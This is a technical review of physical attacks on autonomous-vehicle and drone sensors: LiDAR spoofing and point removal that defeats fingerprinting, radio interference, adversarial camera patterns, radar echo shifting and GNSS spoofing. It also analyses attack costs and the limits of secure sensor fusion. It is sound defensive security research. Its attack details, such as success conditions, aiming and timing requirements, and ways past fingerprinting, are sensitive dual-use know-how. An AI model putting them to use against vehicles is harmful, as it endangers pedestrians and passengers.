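An attacker who wants a LiDAR to detect a fake car must make each pulse arrive at a particular moment, but pulses arriving at almost any moment can hide a real one. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* introduced high-frequency removal, an attack based on this difference. The attacker fires pulses more frequently than the LiDAR does, so that a false pulse arrives whenever the sensor can receive a reflection. The points that belonged to a pedestrian or a car move to random distances, and the detector finds no object among them. Timing randomisation does not stop this attack, because the attacker does not need to follow the sensor's schedule. In an outdoor test with stationary vehicles, five cars disappeared from Apollo's detections for more than 10 seconds.

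Fingerprinting initially looked like a strong defence. The researchers simulated a car driven by Apollo at 40 km/h towards a stopped car. When the attack began 18 metres away or more, the car crashed in all ten runs with three of the four LiDARs they modelled, including one with randomised timing. With the fourth, the XT32, which uses fingerprinting, it never crashed. The attack still fooled Apollo's detector in 32% of cases, but probably not often enough to fool the tracker.

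That result held only until someone designed an attack for fingerprinting. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, started from the observation that the sensor has to tolerate a small error in the gap between pulses. Let $T_\alpha$ be that tolerance and $T_A$ the time between the attacker's pulses. In the ideal case, the chance that a false return passes the check is

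$$P = \min\!\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right).$$

If the gap between the attacker's pulses is ten times the tolerance, one false return in ten gets through, and if the gap is shorter than the tolerance, all of them do. A laser that fires this quickly soon heats up and weakens, so Sato and colleagues fired only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, and let the laser cool for the rest of each rotation.

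In the laboratory, this adaptive version removed 96% of the XT32's points within an area 20 degrees wide. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. The same sensor had appeared strong in the earlier study, where it let through about 2%, because that study tested a fixed attack.

Fingerprinting still makes the attack harder. The attacker now needs a receiver that picks up the LiDAR's pulses and must know roughly when the scan will reach the object. The area they can erase is also smaller. When Sato and colleagues widened the attack to 60 degrees, they removed only 38% of the XT32's points. However, a third model, the Livox Mid-360, had such a loose fingerprint that the original attack erased everything in the target area. A buyer therefore learns little from a data sheet that lists fingerprinting without a measurement of its strength.

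A cheaper countermeasure is to detect the attack. High-frequency removal leaves a patch of randomly scattered points that rarely occurs in normal driving, and both studies suggest checking for it. The check would not restore the missing pedestrian, but it would flag that part of the scene as unreliable. The planner could then treat it as an area the sensor cannot see, which is much easier to handle than an object hidden without warning.

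### LiDAR on a moving car

Before 2025, researchers had tested LiDAR spoofing mostly on stationary sensors, and on moving ones at no more than 5 km/h. Aiming was a large part of the problem, since an error of one degree at 100 metres puts the beam 1.7 metres off target. An ordinary camera with a trained detector could find the LiDAR on a car's roof at 5 metres but not at 10. Sato and colleagues instead used an infrared camera to detect the LiDAR's laser light and a motor to keep the attacking laser pointed at the LiDAR. A LiDAR cannot avoid this tracking by turning off its laser, because it has to emit light to work.

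Sato and colleagues ran the experiment on a private road. The equipment stood 2 metres from the lane, and a pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the equipment. A human driver approached from about 110 metres away in a vehicle with a LiDAR on its roof. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured the results within 70 metres. They used the original removal attack against one LiDAR with randomised timing, and the adaptive attack against one with fingerprinting.

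The table gives the success rates at 60 km/h, alongside the shares of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian without any attack. These shares are calculated from the detection rates that Sato and colleagues report.

| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised timing: attack success | Missed with no attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Missed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
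| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The attack worked against randomised timing at the distances where a car must detect a pedestrian to stop in time. Sato and colleagues put the braking distance from 60 km/h at 20 metres, excluding reaction time. If the software needs half a second to respond, the car travels another 8 metres, so it must detect the pedestrian from at least about 28 metres away. The attack succeeded in 96% of scans between 20 and 30 metres.

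The result for fingerprinting is less clear. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres its success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect at that distance. Below 10 metres the success rate was lower than the ordinary miss rate, which makes those figures hard to interpret. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to scans in which their receiver missed the LiDAR's light, and they expect better equipment to correct this.

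The samples are also small. At ten scans per second, a car moving at 60 km/h records about six scans in 10 metres, so four runs give about 24. Each scan therefore changes the success rate by about 4 percentage points, and 96% means roughly 23 scans out of 24. Scans from the same run are not independent either. But the success rate did not fall as speed rose, so the 24 runs at all speeds support each other. Together they are good evidence that an attacker can follow a fast car on a road like this one, although they do not give a precise success rate.

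The road was straight and flat, and the researchers knew the height of the LiDAR, so they only had to aim horizontally. The attack also had to remove about 95% of the pedestrian's points, or the detector would usually find the pedestrian again. With one laser beam instead of two, the attack at 60 km/h removed only 63% of the points between 20 and 30 metres.

In a separate test, a small experimental vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car but drove into the car when attacked at 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. Its only LiDAR was an older type with neither randomised timing nor fingerprinting. The study did not include an attack on a computer-driven car at 60 km/h, so combining the two results requires assuming how that car would have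 behaved.

The sensors on commercial robotaxis may respond differently from those tested. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato and colleagues could not test Waymo's LiDARs, which are not for sale, or some newer types that measure distance by other methods. They informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight autonomous driving companies of their findings before publication, and one carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

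### LiDAR: radio interference and rain

An attacker can also disturb a LiDAR with radio signals instead of light. The wiring inside the sensor acts as an unintended antenna, so a strong signal can induce currents in it. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, tested this on five commercial LiDARs. Interference with the receiving circuit shifted distances, removed points or added false ones. They also found that an attacker can trigger the LiDAR's own fault protection. The sensor monitors its temperature, voltage and motor, and shuts down or discards data when it detects a fault. Disturbing those monitors can switch it off until someone restarts it.

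Fingerprinting probably would not stop this kind of attack, because it checks incoming light and the monitors are separate circuits. Distance is the main limitation. Jin and colleagues hid a car from up to 5.5 metres away, but could switch off two of the LiDARs only from 30 and 50 centimetres. Aiming is easier than with a laser, since an antenna 1 metre away could point 35 degrees to the side and still hide the target.

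They also tested the attack on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. When they followed it closely, they hid their own car in 436 of 500 frames over five trials. When they attacked from the roadside as the car turned, they succeeded in 167 of 200. An attacker can get this close to a robotaxi at a red light, but would struggle to stay close to one at speed.

The smallest effect, distance errors of up to 10 centimetres, left five detectors with more than 92% of their normal accuracy. Shielding, filters and circuits that cancel interference can all protect a LiDAR, at extra cost. Jin and colleagues argue that current standards for electromagnetic testing are too weak, since all five LiDAR products were already on the market. They did not test a commercial autonomous vehicle.

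Rain changes the odds for both sides. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, use a simple model for the strength of an echo from a surface of reflectivity $\rho$ at distance $z$, in rain of $R$ millimetres per hour:

$$P(z) = \frac{\rho}{z^2}\exp\!\left(-0.02\,R^{0.6}z\right).$$

In this model, rain of 10 millimetres per hour reduces an echo from 20 metres away to about 20% of its clear-weather strength. An attacker's pulse from the same distance crosses the rain only once, so it keeps about 45%. Rain therefore makes the attacker's pulse stronger relative to the real echo, but it also makes the LiDAR's signal harder for the attacker to receive. Capraru and colleagues calculate that rain drastically shortens the attacker's effective range, though never to less than 6 metres.

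Rain also makes a false object easier to pass off as real. A real car 13 metres away returned about 100 points in moderate rain and 50 in a downpour, so a sparse false car looks less suspicious. According to Capraru and colleagues, 10 to 20 well-chosen points can be enough. Rain weakens physical checks too, because more than 90% of the ground points beyond 12 metres can disappear on a wet road. The gaps look like the shadows that real objects cast, and few beams are left for Sun and colleagues' check, which counts those that pass through an object.

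The figure of 10 to 20 points comes from a computer search for the positions that most affect the detector. An attacker would then have to place each point accurately, which randomised timing is meant to prevent. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in software checks in wet weather than of a practical laser attack on a rainy road. It also means that a designer who measures false alarms only on dry days will set the thresholds for those checks wrongly.

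### Cameras: ink, light and sound

A printed pattern is the simplest attack to deploy because the attacker doesn't have to aim or time anything once it is in place. The camera records the pattern correctly, so any defense has to come from the software that interprets the image. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey mainly about LiDAR, describes cameras as prime targets for such stickers and patches.

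Distance limits how much of a pattern's detail a camera can resolve. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers $fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$, a sign 75 centimetres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres. At 50 metres, a detail 5 centimetres across covers a single pixel. Fine patterns therefore stop working at long range, and the attacker has to use coarse shapes or accept a shorter attack that works only at close range.

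Zhao and colleagues (2019) reported in *Seeing isn't Believing* that physical patterns deceived two common detectors from up to 25 metres away. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in just under two seconds. Deceiving the detector for that long may make the car miss a sign, but the tracker may already have registered the sign from further away. The attacker also needs the target model or a good substitute, and a pattern that works on a research detector may fail on a commercial sign-recognition system.

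An attacker can wait to project a pattern until a particular car approaches, and the pattern leaves no trace. But a projector can only add light, so the pattern is harder to see on a surface that is already bright. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over one square metre adds 3,000 lux. Direct sunlight provides about 100,000 lux, so the pattern changes the brightness by 3% and nearly disappears. On a street lit to 10 lux, the projector adds 300 times as much light as the street lighting provides. Designers can therefore treat projection mainly as a threat at night, in tunnels and in deep shade.

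Attackers can use infrared light to avoid being noticed. Image sensors respond to wavelengths just beyond human vision, so an infrared spot on a sign can be bright in the image but invisible to passers-by. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), by a group that included Sato, describes an attack on traffic-sign recognition that uses reflected infrared laser light. The countermeasure is a filter in front of the image sensor that blocks infrared. Most consumer cameras have one, and Sato and colleagues had to remove it from their tracking camera before it could detect LiDAR light. Some designers leave the filter out because it reduces sensitivity in the dark.

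An attacker can use sound to disrupt a camera's image stabiliser. The gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure camera shake contain tiny vibrating parts, and sound at the right pitch can make them register movement that is not happening. The stabiliser then corrects for this false movement and blurs the image. *Poltergeist* (Ji and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can shape this blur to make detectors miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that do not exist.

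This attack works only on a camera whose stabiliser responds to sound, and the attacker must know enough about the motion sensor to find the right frequency. Sound pressure from a small source is inversely proportional to distance, so a speaker 10 metres away has to produce ten times the pressure of one at 1 metre for the same effect. A designer can choose a camera without motion-based stabilisation, put damping material around the motion sensor, or compare its readings with those of a second sensor mounted elsewhere. The attack is more serious for a drone because the same sound could also disturb its flight.

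### Radar: moving an echo

For a chirp that rises at a rate $S$, the frequency of an echo from distance $d$ lags the radar's current transmission by

$$f_b = \frac{2Sd}{c}.$$

A device that reflects the chirp and shifts its frequency by $\delta$ changes the computed distance by $c\delta/(2S)$. The false echo can appear closer or farther away than the device, depending on the direction of the shift.

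*mmSpoof* (Vennam and colleagues, 2023) used this principle. Earlier attackers had to transmit their own chirp in step with the radar, which requires very precise timing. A modulated reflector returns the radar's own chirp, so the timing is correct automatically. The researchers controlled both the distance and the speed of the false object, because an object that moves 10 metres closer every second while its Doppler reading stays at zero is easy to reject. They tested their device against commercial radars in driving scenarios.

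*MadRadar* (Hunt and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the radar's settings, because the transmitter first measures them and then designs a signal to match. A prototype built on a programmable radio could add, move and remove objects in the radar's output. A radar reports an echo only if it stands out from the background, so an attacker can hide a real car by raising that background.

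The attacker has an advantage in signal strength. A radar wave spreads out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the attacker's signal, which travels only one way, weakens with the square. Between 10 and 100 metres, the echo weakens by a factor of 10,000 and the attacker's signal by a factor of 100. Matching the radar's signal is therefore harder for the attacker than transmitting enough power.

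The radar's main internal countermeasure is to vary the slope, timing or frequency of its chirps unpredictably. As with LiDAR, this hinders an attacker who has to predict the next signal. It is less effective against a reflector that shifts the frequency of whatever signal arrives and sends it back. If that shift is fixed, however, changing the slope changes the distance at which the false object appears, so the radar can look for objects that jump when the slope changes. The attacker is also limited because the false echo arrives from the direction of the device. A device on a vehicle ahead can place a convincing car in the middle of the lane, but a single device beside the road cannot easily do so.

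Both are prototypes, and neither establishes how often an attack would succeed against a production car in traffic. But they show that radar can be attacked too.

### Satellite positioning: jamming and spoofing

GNSS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, at roughly $10^{-16}$ watts. Jamming them therefore requires no knowledge of the receiver, no timing and little aiming, and a more powerful jammer has a longer range.

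Jamming is also the sensor attack with the clearest record outside the laboratory. In June 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the airline association IATA reported that GPS signal losses on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. This figure counts only lost signals, not how often receivers accepted a false position.

It also cannot be applied directly to cars. A radio signal of this kind travels roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits how far away a transmitter on the ground can be and still reach a receiver. The distance to the horizon from height $h$ is about $\sqrt{2R_E h}$, where $R_E$ is the Earth's radius. This is about 360 kilometres for an airliner at 10 kilometres, 36 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres, and 5 kilometres for a car's roof antenna. Buildings shorten the car's distance further. A drone is therefore exposed to many more potential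 jammers than a robotaxi in the same area.

Spoofing is harder, because the receiver also calculates its own clock error. If an attacker delays all the satellite signals equally, only the calculated clock error changes, not the calculated position. To move that position 100 metres east, the attacker has to shorten the apparent distance to a satellite low in the east by nearly 100 metres, lengthen the distance to one low in the west by the same amount, and leave the distance to one directly overhead almost unchanged. The attacker also has to keep all the signals consistent with each other as the vehicle moves.

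The attacker also has to make the receiver switch to the false signals. They can do this gradually if they know the vehicle's position well enough to match the real signals first. Otherwise they can jam the receiver and let it lock onto the false signals when it recovers, but the receiver can detect the gap and the sudden jump that follows. A simpler option is to record real signals at one place and retransmit them, which makes the receiver calculate the recording antenna's position instead of its own.

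Authentication now stops some of these attacks. A service that adds a digital signature to the navigation messages of Europe's Galileo system was declared operational in July 2025, and receivers that support it can reject forged messages. However, the signature stays valid if an attacker retransmits the real signal with a delay, so it does not prove that the signal came directly from the satellite.

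An antenna with several elements can help detect spoofing because real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas those from one spoofer all arrive from the same direction. Receivers can also check for sudden changes in signal strength or in their clock error. A robotaxi has room for such an antenna, but a small drone may not. An attacker who shifts the drone's reported position slowly enough may also stay within the errors that its inertial sensors normally accumulate.

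### What a low price leaves out

Studies of physical attacks often report the price of the equipment. Sato and colleagues report $2,300 for theirs, but this covers only the parts they assembled. They also needed about $11,400 of laboratory equipment and a laptop to run it. They expect that cheaper components could replace the most expensive instrument with some engineering work, but in their slides they list the high cost of that work as a limitation of the attack.

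The gap is wider for radio interference. Jin and colleagues used $168 worth of parts to reproduce three of their four effects on one LiDAR, but they had already found the right signal using high-end equipment. Drawing a false shape required more capable equipment costing $2,300. Neither study's figures include the price of a LiDAR to practise on.

Some equipment is also hard to move or hide. Capraru and colleagues estimate that an earlier laser attack between two moving cars needed at least 3 kilograms of equipment on the roof and 17 in the trunk.

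A more useful estimate is the expected cost of one success:

$$K = D + E + \frac{a}{p}$$

Here $D$ is the cost of developing the attack, $E$ the price of the equipment, $a$ the cost of each attempt and $p$ the chance that an attempt works. If an engineer paid $10,000 a month took three months to develop the $168 set, the parts would make up less than 1% of the sum of the first two terms. $D$ may be small for someone who can copy a published design.

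$p$ is usually lower than the published success rate, because researchers count only attempts made with the target in position and the equipment working. Suppose the right car passes in the right lane on half of all evenings, and the equipment works on four of those evenings out of five. A 96% success rate then becomes 38% per evening. Failed attempts also take time and give the police more chances to find the attacker.

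The table below lists what each attack requires. The LiDAR entries come mostly from physical measurements. Most entries for cameras, radar and GNSS are inferred from how the attack works, so they are starting assumptions for a designer to test.

| Attack | Proximity | Aiming | Timing | Knowledge | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR: draw a chosen shape | Tens of metres | Precise; tracking if the car moves | Nanoseconds | Predictable scan pattern, so older models | Invisible light, equipment at the roadside |
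| LiDAR: erase by high-frequency pulses | Up to about 110 m shown | Precise tracking | None | Sensor height; flat road | As above |
| LiDAR: erase despite fingerprinting | Clear effect beyond about 30 m, uncertain closer | Precise tracking | Rough match to the scan | Scan pattern | As above |
| LiDAR: radio interference | Up to 5.5 m; under 1 m to switch it off | Loose | None to erase, precise to draw | Sensor model and a practice unit | Antenna close to the car |
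| Camera: printed pattern | Up to about 25 m from the camera | None once in place | None | Detector or a substitute | Visible pattern, attacker absent |
| Camera: projected or infrared light | Line of sight to the surface | At the surface | While the car approaches | Detector or a substitute; no infrared filter for infrared | Projection visible, infrared not |
| Camera: sound | Probably a few metres | Moderate | Little | Pitch that affects the motion sensor | Speaker near the camera |
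| Radar: false or hidden object | Within the radar's view | Towards the radar | Automatic with a reflector, precise with a transmitter | Chirp settings, which the attacker can measure | Invisible signal, device in view |
| GNSS: jamming | Metres to many kilometres, depending on power | Little | None | Frequency band | Receiver notices the loss |
| GNSS: spoofing | Similar to jamming | Little | Precise across all satellites | Vehicle's position, for a smooth takeover | Receiver may notice nothing |

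## Calculating what an extra sensor adds

An attacker usually needs to deceive only some of a vehicle's sensors to change what it does, and can choose the combination that takes the least effort. An extra sensor is worth the amount by which it raises that minimum effort. This can be far less than the effort of deceiving the new sensor itself, and an extra sensor can even make an attack easier. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) similarly analyzes whether an attack on a particular set of sensors can affect the safety of a system run by a control program.

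### The cheapest set of sensors

Let $c(S)$ be the price of deceiving every sensor in a set $S$ at the same time. The attacker pays

$$C = \min_{S \in W} c(S),$$

where $W$ contains every set of sensors whose failure changes the decision. Which sets belong to $W$ depends on the rule that turns sensor reports into a decision.

In an invented example, deceiving a car's camera takes 1 unit of effort, its radar 5 and its LiDAR 20. Hiding an object is assumed to take as much effort as creating a false one, and the attacker has to attack each sensor separately, so the efforts add up. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an object, hiding a pedestrian means deceiving all three sensors, which takes 26 units. Creating a false pedestrian takes only 1 unit, because deceiving the camera is enough. If all three sensors must agree before the car brakes, hiding a pedestrian takes 1 unit and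 creating a false one takes 26. If two of the three must agree, either attack takes 6 units, because the attacker can deceive just the camera and the radar.

| The car brakes if | Cost of hiding an object | Cost of creating one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 26 | 1 |
| Two of three report it | 6 | 6 |
| All three report it | 1 | 26 |

Under the two-of-three rule, the attacker can succeed without deceiving the LiDAR. Replacing it with a model that takes 200 units of effort to deceive would leave the total effort required at 6, whereas making the radar twice as hard to deceive would raise the total to 11.

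Suppose the car brakes when at least $k$ of its $n$ sensors report an object. An attacker must silence $n-k+1$ sensors to hide an object and deceive $k$ to create a false one. These two numbers add up to $n+1$, so an extra sensor forces the attacker to deceive one more sensor either to hide an object or to create a false one, but not both.

Adding a sensor that is easy to deceive can make the car easier to attack if that sensor gets an equal vote. Suppose the designer adds a second camera, which also takes 1 unit to deceive, and still requires two sensors to report an object. Hiding an object now takes 7 units instead of 6, but creating a false one takes only 2, because deceiving the two cameras is enough. If the same sticker deceives both cameras, creating a false object takes 1 unit. The designer can avoid this by giving the two cameras one shared vote.

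The right rule depends on which error does more harm. A robotaxi that misses a pedestrian may kill them, which favours braking when any one sensor reports an object. But under that rule the car also brakes for every sensor's ordinary false alarms. If each of three sensors reports one nonexistent object per 1,000 kilometres, and never at the same moment as another, the car brakes for three nonexistent objects over that distance. Uber delayed braking by a second in the Tempe car because of false alarms like these.

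An attacker who can reach the road can put a real traffic cone on it, which also limits how much it is worth spending on protection against phantom objects. Making a phantom cost far more than a cone does little to stop such an attacker. The protection matters more on a motorway, where an attacker may be able to use a phantom to cause a sudden stop from a distance and leave nothing behind.

A learned fusion network such as Waymo's encoder follows no explicit vote, so a tester has to find the cheapest set by attacking it.

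### When prices stop adding up

Now suppose the attacker finds an object that deceives the camera and the LiDAR together for 3 units, whereas deceiving them separately would take 21. Under the any-one rule, hiding the pedestrian now takes this object and an attack on the radar, for a total of 8 units instead of 26. Under the two-of-three rule, the object alone is enough, and the total falls from 6 units to 3. If all three sensors must agree, the total stays at 1 unit, because deceiving the camera alone is still enough.

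With only the camera and radar, hiding the pedestrian under the any-one rule would take the attacker 6 units. Adding the LiDAR raises that to 26 if the attacker has to deceive it separately, but only to 8 if the shared object exists. The LiDAR therefore adds 20 units of protection in the first case and 2 in the second, even though it is no easier to attack on its own. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, reports a real example, in which two small objects of a single type hid a car from LiDAR, camera and radar.

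### Why independence fails

Attacks also fail some of the time, so a designer may prefer to work with probabilities. Suppose, again as an invented example, that an attempt deceives the camera with probability 0.9, the radar with 0.5 and the LiDAR with 0.3. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.135.$$

If an attacker attacks every sensor, hiding an object under the any-one rule requires all three to fail, which has a chance of $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.135$. Under the two-of-three rule, at least two must fail, and the chance is 0.60. Under the all-agree rule, one failure is enough, and the chance is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.965$.

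If the attacker pays the full cost of each attempt, one success under the any-one rule costs $26/0.135$ on average, or about 193 units. Under the two-of-three rule, the attacker does better to attack only the camera and radar, which costs 6 units and works 45% of the time. That averages about 13 units per success, compared with 43 for attacking all three sensors, including the LiDAR. Under the all-agree rule, attacking the camera alone costs about 1.1 units per success. On these numbers, combining diverse sensors with the any-one rule protects pedestrians very well.

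Most of that protection comes from multiplying the failure probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent: a camera failure doesn't change the probability that the LiDAR fails too. This can be a fair approximation for random faults, since a loose radar connector does not make a camera lens dirty. It is already doubtful in fog, which affects the camera and the LiDAR together. An attacker has reason to look for such shared failures, because each one removes the need to defeat another sensor separately.

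They don't necessarily need a special object to do this. Suppose the probabilities above (0.9, 0.5 and 0.3) are averages over two equally common conditions. In the first, the attack deceives the camera, radar and LiDAR with probabilities 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and in the second with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Even if the outcomes are independent within each condition, an attacker who waits for the first condition deceives all three sensors with probability 0.54, four times the designer's estimate.

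A safer calculation does not assume independence. All three sensors can fail together no more often than the one that fails least, so the attacker's chance under the any-one rule is at most 0.3. Under the two-of-three rule it is at most 0.8, because the radar, the LiDAR or both must fail, and under the all-agree rule it could be 1. These limits hold only if each probability is the attacker's best chance against that sensor in any condition they can choose. In the example with two conditions, the LiDAR's probability would have to be 0.6 instead of 0.3. The designer therefore needs a worst-case test of the strongest sensor more than a set of average failure rates.

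### Why fewer than half the sensors may be corrupted

Control theorists have studied a related problem called secure state estimation. Software has to work out a vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, while an attacker controls some of the sensors and the software does not know which. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the system as

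$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C\,x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}.$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the state at time $t$, and the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The matrix $C$ describes what each of the $p$ sensors measures, $y^{(t)}$ contains their readings, and $e^{(t)}$ is what the attacker adds to those readings. An uncorrupted sensor's entry in $e^{(t)}$ is always zero, and a corrupted sensor's entry can be any number. The attacker corrupts at most $s$ sensors.

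An attacker who can control up to $s$ sensors can make recovery impossible if at most $2s$ sensors would give different readings for two possible positions of a vehicle, $a$ and $b$. The attacker divides those sensors into groups $G$ and $H$, with at most $s$ in each. If the vehicle is at $a$, they make $G$ report the readings for $b$. If it is at $b$, they make $H$ report the readings for $a$. In both cases, $G$ reports the readings for $b$, $H$ reports those for $a$ and all other sensors read the same, so no software can tell the two positions apart.

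Recovery therefore requires that any two states produce different readings on more than $2s$ sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the same condition as a requirement that the state remain observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed. At least one sensor must remain, so $p$ must be larger than $2s$, which means the attacker must control fewer than half of the sensors. A system with three or four sensors can tolerate at most one corrupted sensor, and a system with five can tolerate at most two.

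The same limit applies to voting rules. A rule that requires reports from $k$ of $n$ sensors tolerates $n-k$ corrupted sensors before it misses a real object and $k-1$ before it accepts a false one. Tolerating $s$ corrupted sensors in both cases therefore requires at least $2s+1$ sensors. With three sensors, that limit is one corrupted sensor. The any-one rule ($k=1$) tolerates two when the attacker is hiding an object, but none when the attacker is creating a false one.

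### Sensors that measure different things

Counting sensors is misleading when they measure different quantities. Suppose a drone carries a satellite receiver, a barometer and a rangefinder pointing down at flat ground. All three measure height, so the software can find the height even if an attacker corrupts one of them. But only the satellite receiver measures horizontal position, so a spoofer can falsify that position and the other two sensors can't reveal the error, even though both are uncorrupted.

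Sensors must therefore be counted separately for each part of the state. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows that software can recover the state efficiently if at least $2s+1$ sensors observe each part, where the parts formally correspond to the eigenvalues of $A$. For a large class of systems, this condition is also necessary. The same counting applies to a robotaxi, which may have several LiDARs but can detect the colour of a traffic light only with its cameras.

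Motion makes the count even harder. Software can calculate a vehicle's speed by comparing successive position readings, but speed readings alone cannot show where the vehicle started. This is why a drone's inertial sensors are a poor check on a slow drift in the position reported by satellite navigation.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems reach the maximum, which means they can tolerate the corruption of any minority of their sensors. "Almost all" refers to all possible values of $A$ and $C$. If the numbers in them are arbitrary, nearly every sensor's readings depend at least slightly on every part of the state. In engineers' models, however, many of those numbers are exactly zero, such as the one for the effect of a drone's horizontal position on its barometer over flat ground.

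Small modelling errors can hide those zeros. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) found that an error of less than 1% in a model of a mobile phone network changed the calculated number of tolerable attacks by a factor of three. The margin, which measures how clearly the remaining data distinguish one state from another, changed by only about 1%. In the drone example, a fitted model might give the barometer a tiny, meaningless dependence on horizontal position, and the exact test would then count it as a position sensor. A designer should therefore report the number of tolerable attacks together with the smallest margin they accepted.

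Al-Eryani also gives two reasons why the limit may be less strict in practice. First, a safety monitor does not need to know the full state, only whether the system is about to leave its safe region. In the network model, this raised the number of tolerable corrupted channels from one to two or three, depending on how the operator defined safety. Second, some channels may be beyond the attacker's reach. Three such trusted channels raised the number from two to six, which was every untrusted channel. A car's wheel-speed sensors might serve as trusted channels against a roadside attacker, but not against one who has broken into the car's software. These results come from a single network layout, so applying them to a vehicle would require repeating the calculation.

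### From the theorem to a vehicle

The basic theorem assumes readings without noise and an exact linear model of the vehicle. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the $2s$ condition to differentially flat systems, a class of nonlinear systems that includes standard models of quadrotor drones. In *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems*, Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2017) allow for noise and modelling errors when designing a cruise controller for an autonomous ground vehicle. They prove that the error an attacker can cause has a limit, which grows in proportion to the noise and modelling errors.

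*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a method for $N$ redundant sensors of which at most $q$ are under attack. It compares groups of $N-q$ sensors and averages a group whose readings agree closely. Suppose three sensors measure a true gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, and one is under attack. The other two read 20.1 and 19.8. If the attacker makes the third sensor read 35, the other two agree best and the estimate is 19.95. If the attacker makes it read 20.3, that reading and 20.1 agree best, and the estimate is 20.2. The attacker has changed the estimate, but only by about as much as ordinary noise could.

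The theorem also assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by saying that taking over a sensor is much slower than running the estimation. That is plausible for an attacker who breaks into sensors one by one, but less convincing for a laser operator, who can move the beam from one LiDAR to another within seconds.

The theory fits object detection less well than position estimation. A vehicle always has a position, which changes according to known physics, whereas a pedestrian may or may not be there and can step out from behind a van without warning. The argument about two indistinguishable situations still applies, with "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" in place of $a$ and $b$, but the guarantees that depend on a model of motion do not apply.

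### What copies of one LiDAR add

A designer can also add a second copy of a sensor the vehicle already has. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (2025), Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues at Southern Methodist University tested this with a digital twin, a simulated car running Autoware in a model of Tokyo's Shinjuku district. They recorded 3,115 scenes with one, two and three virtual LiDARs. With two LiDARs, the second sat about 7 centimetres above or below the first. With three, the extra units sat 55 centimetres to either side of the central one. The software merged all the points into one cloud before looking for objects.

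Lee and colleagues then altered the recorded data from the central LiDAR to imitate two hiding attacks. One moved up to 400 of an object's points by 1 to 3 metres. The other erased every point within an angle of up to 40 degrees. They defined the success rate as the share of previously detected objects that the software missed after the attack.

| Attack at full strength, hiding vehicles | Reduction in success with two LiDARs | With three LiDARs |
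|---|---|---|
| Moving points | About 75% | About 83% |
| Erasing a sector | About 65% | About 83% |

These reductions are relative to the single-LiDAR car. If an attack hid 70% of vehicles from one LiDAR, an 83% reduction would still leave 12% hidden. The study's other measure of detection suggests a stronger effect. When the attack moved 400 points, the software found only about 30% of vehicles with one LiDAR but more than 99% with two or three. At that detection rate, almost no attacks could have succeeded, so the two measures are inconsistent unless they count matches differently. The finding that extra LiDARs help is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

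Erasing a sector made the software miss vehicles even though a second LiDAR was recording the same scene from almost the same place. The merged cloud should still have been about as good as the cloud from one healthy LiDAR, so the missed vehicles may have been ones the software could find only with twice as many points. In that case, the attack removed the benefit of the second LiDAR and left the protection of one working LiDAR.

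Lee and colleagues report reductions of up to 100% for pedestrians, but this result means little because, with one LiDAR, the software found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack. They also did not test false objects. Merging the point clouds may protect less against these, since a LiDAR that is not under attack adds the points of a real car but does not delete the points of a false one.

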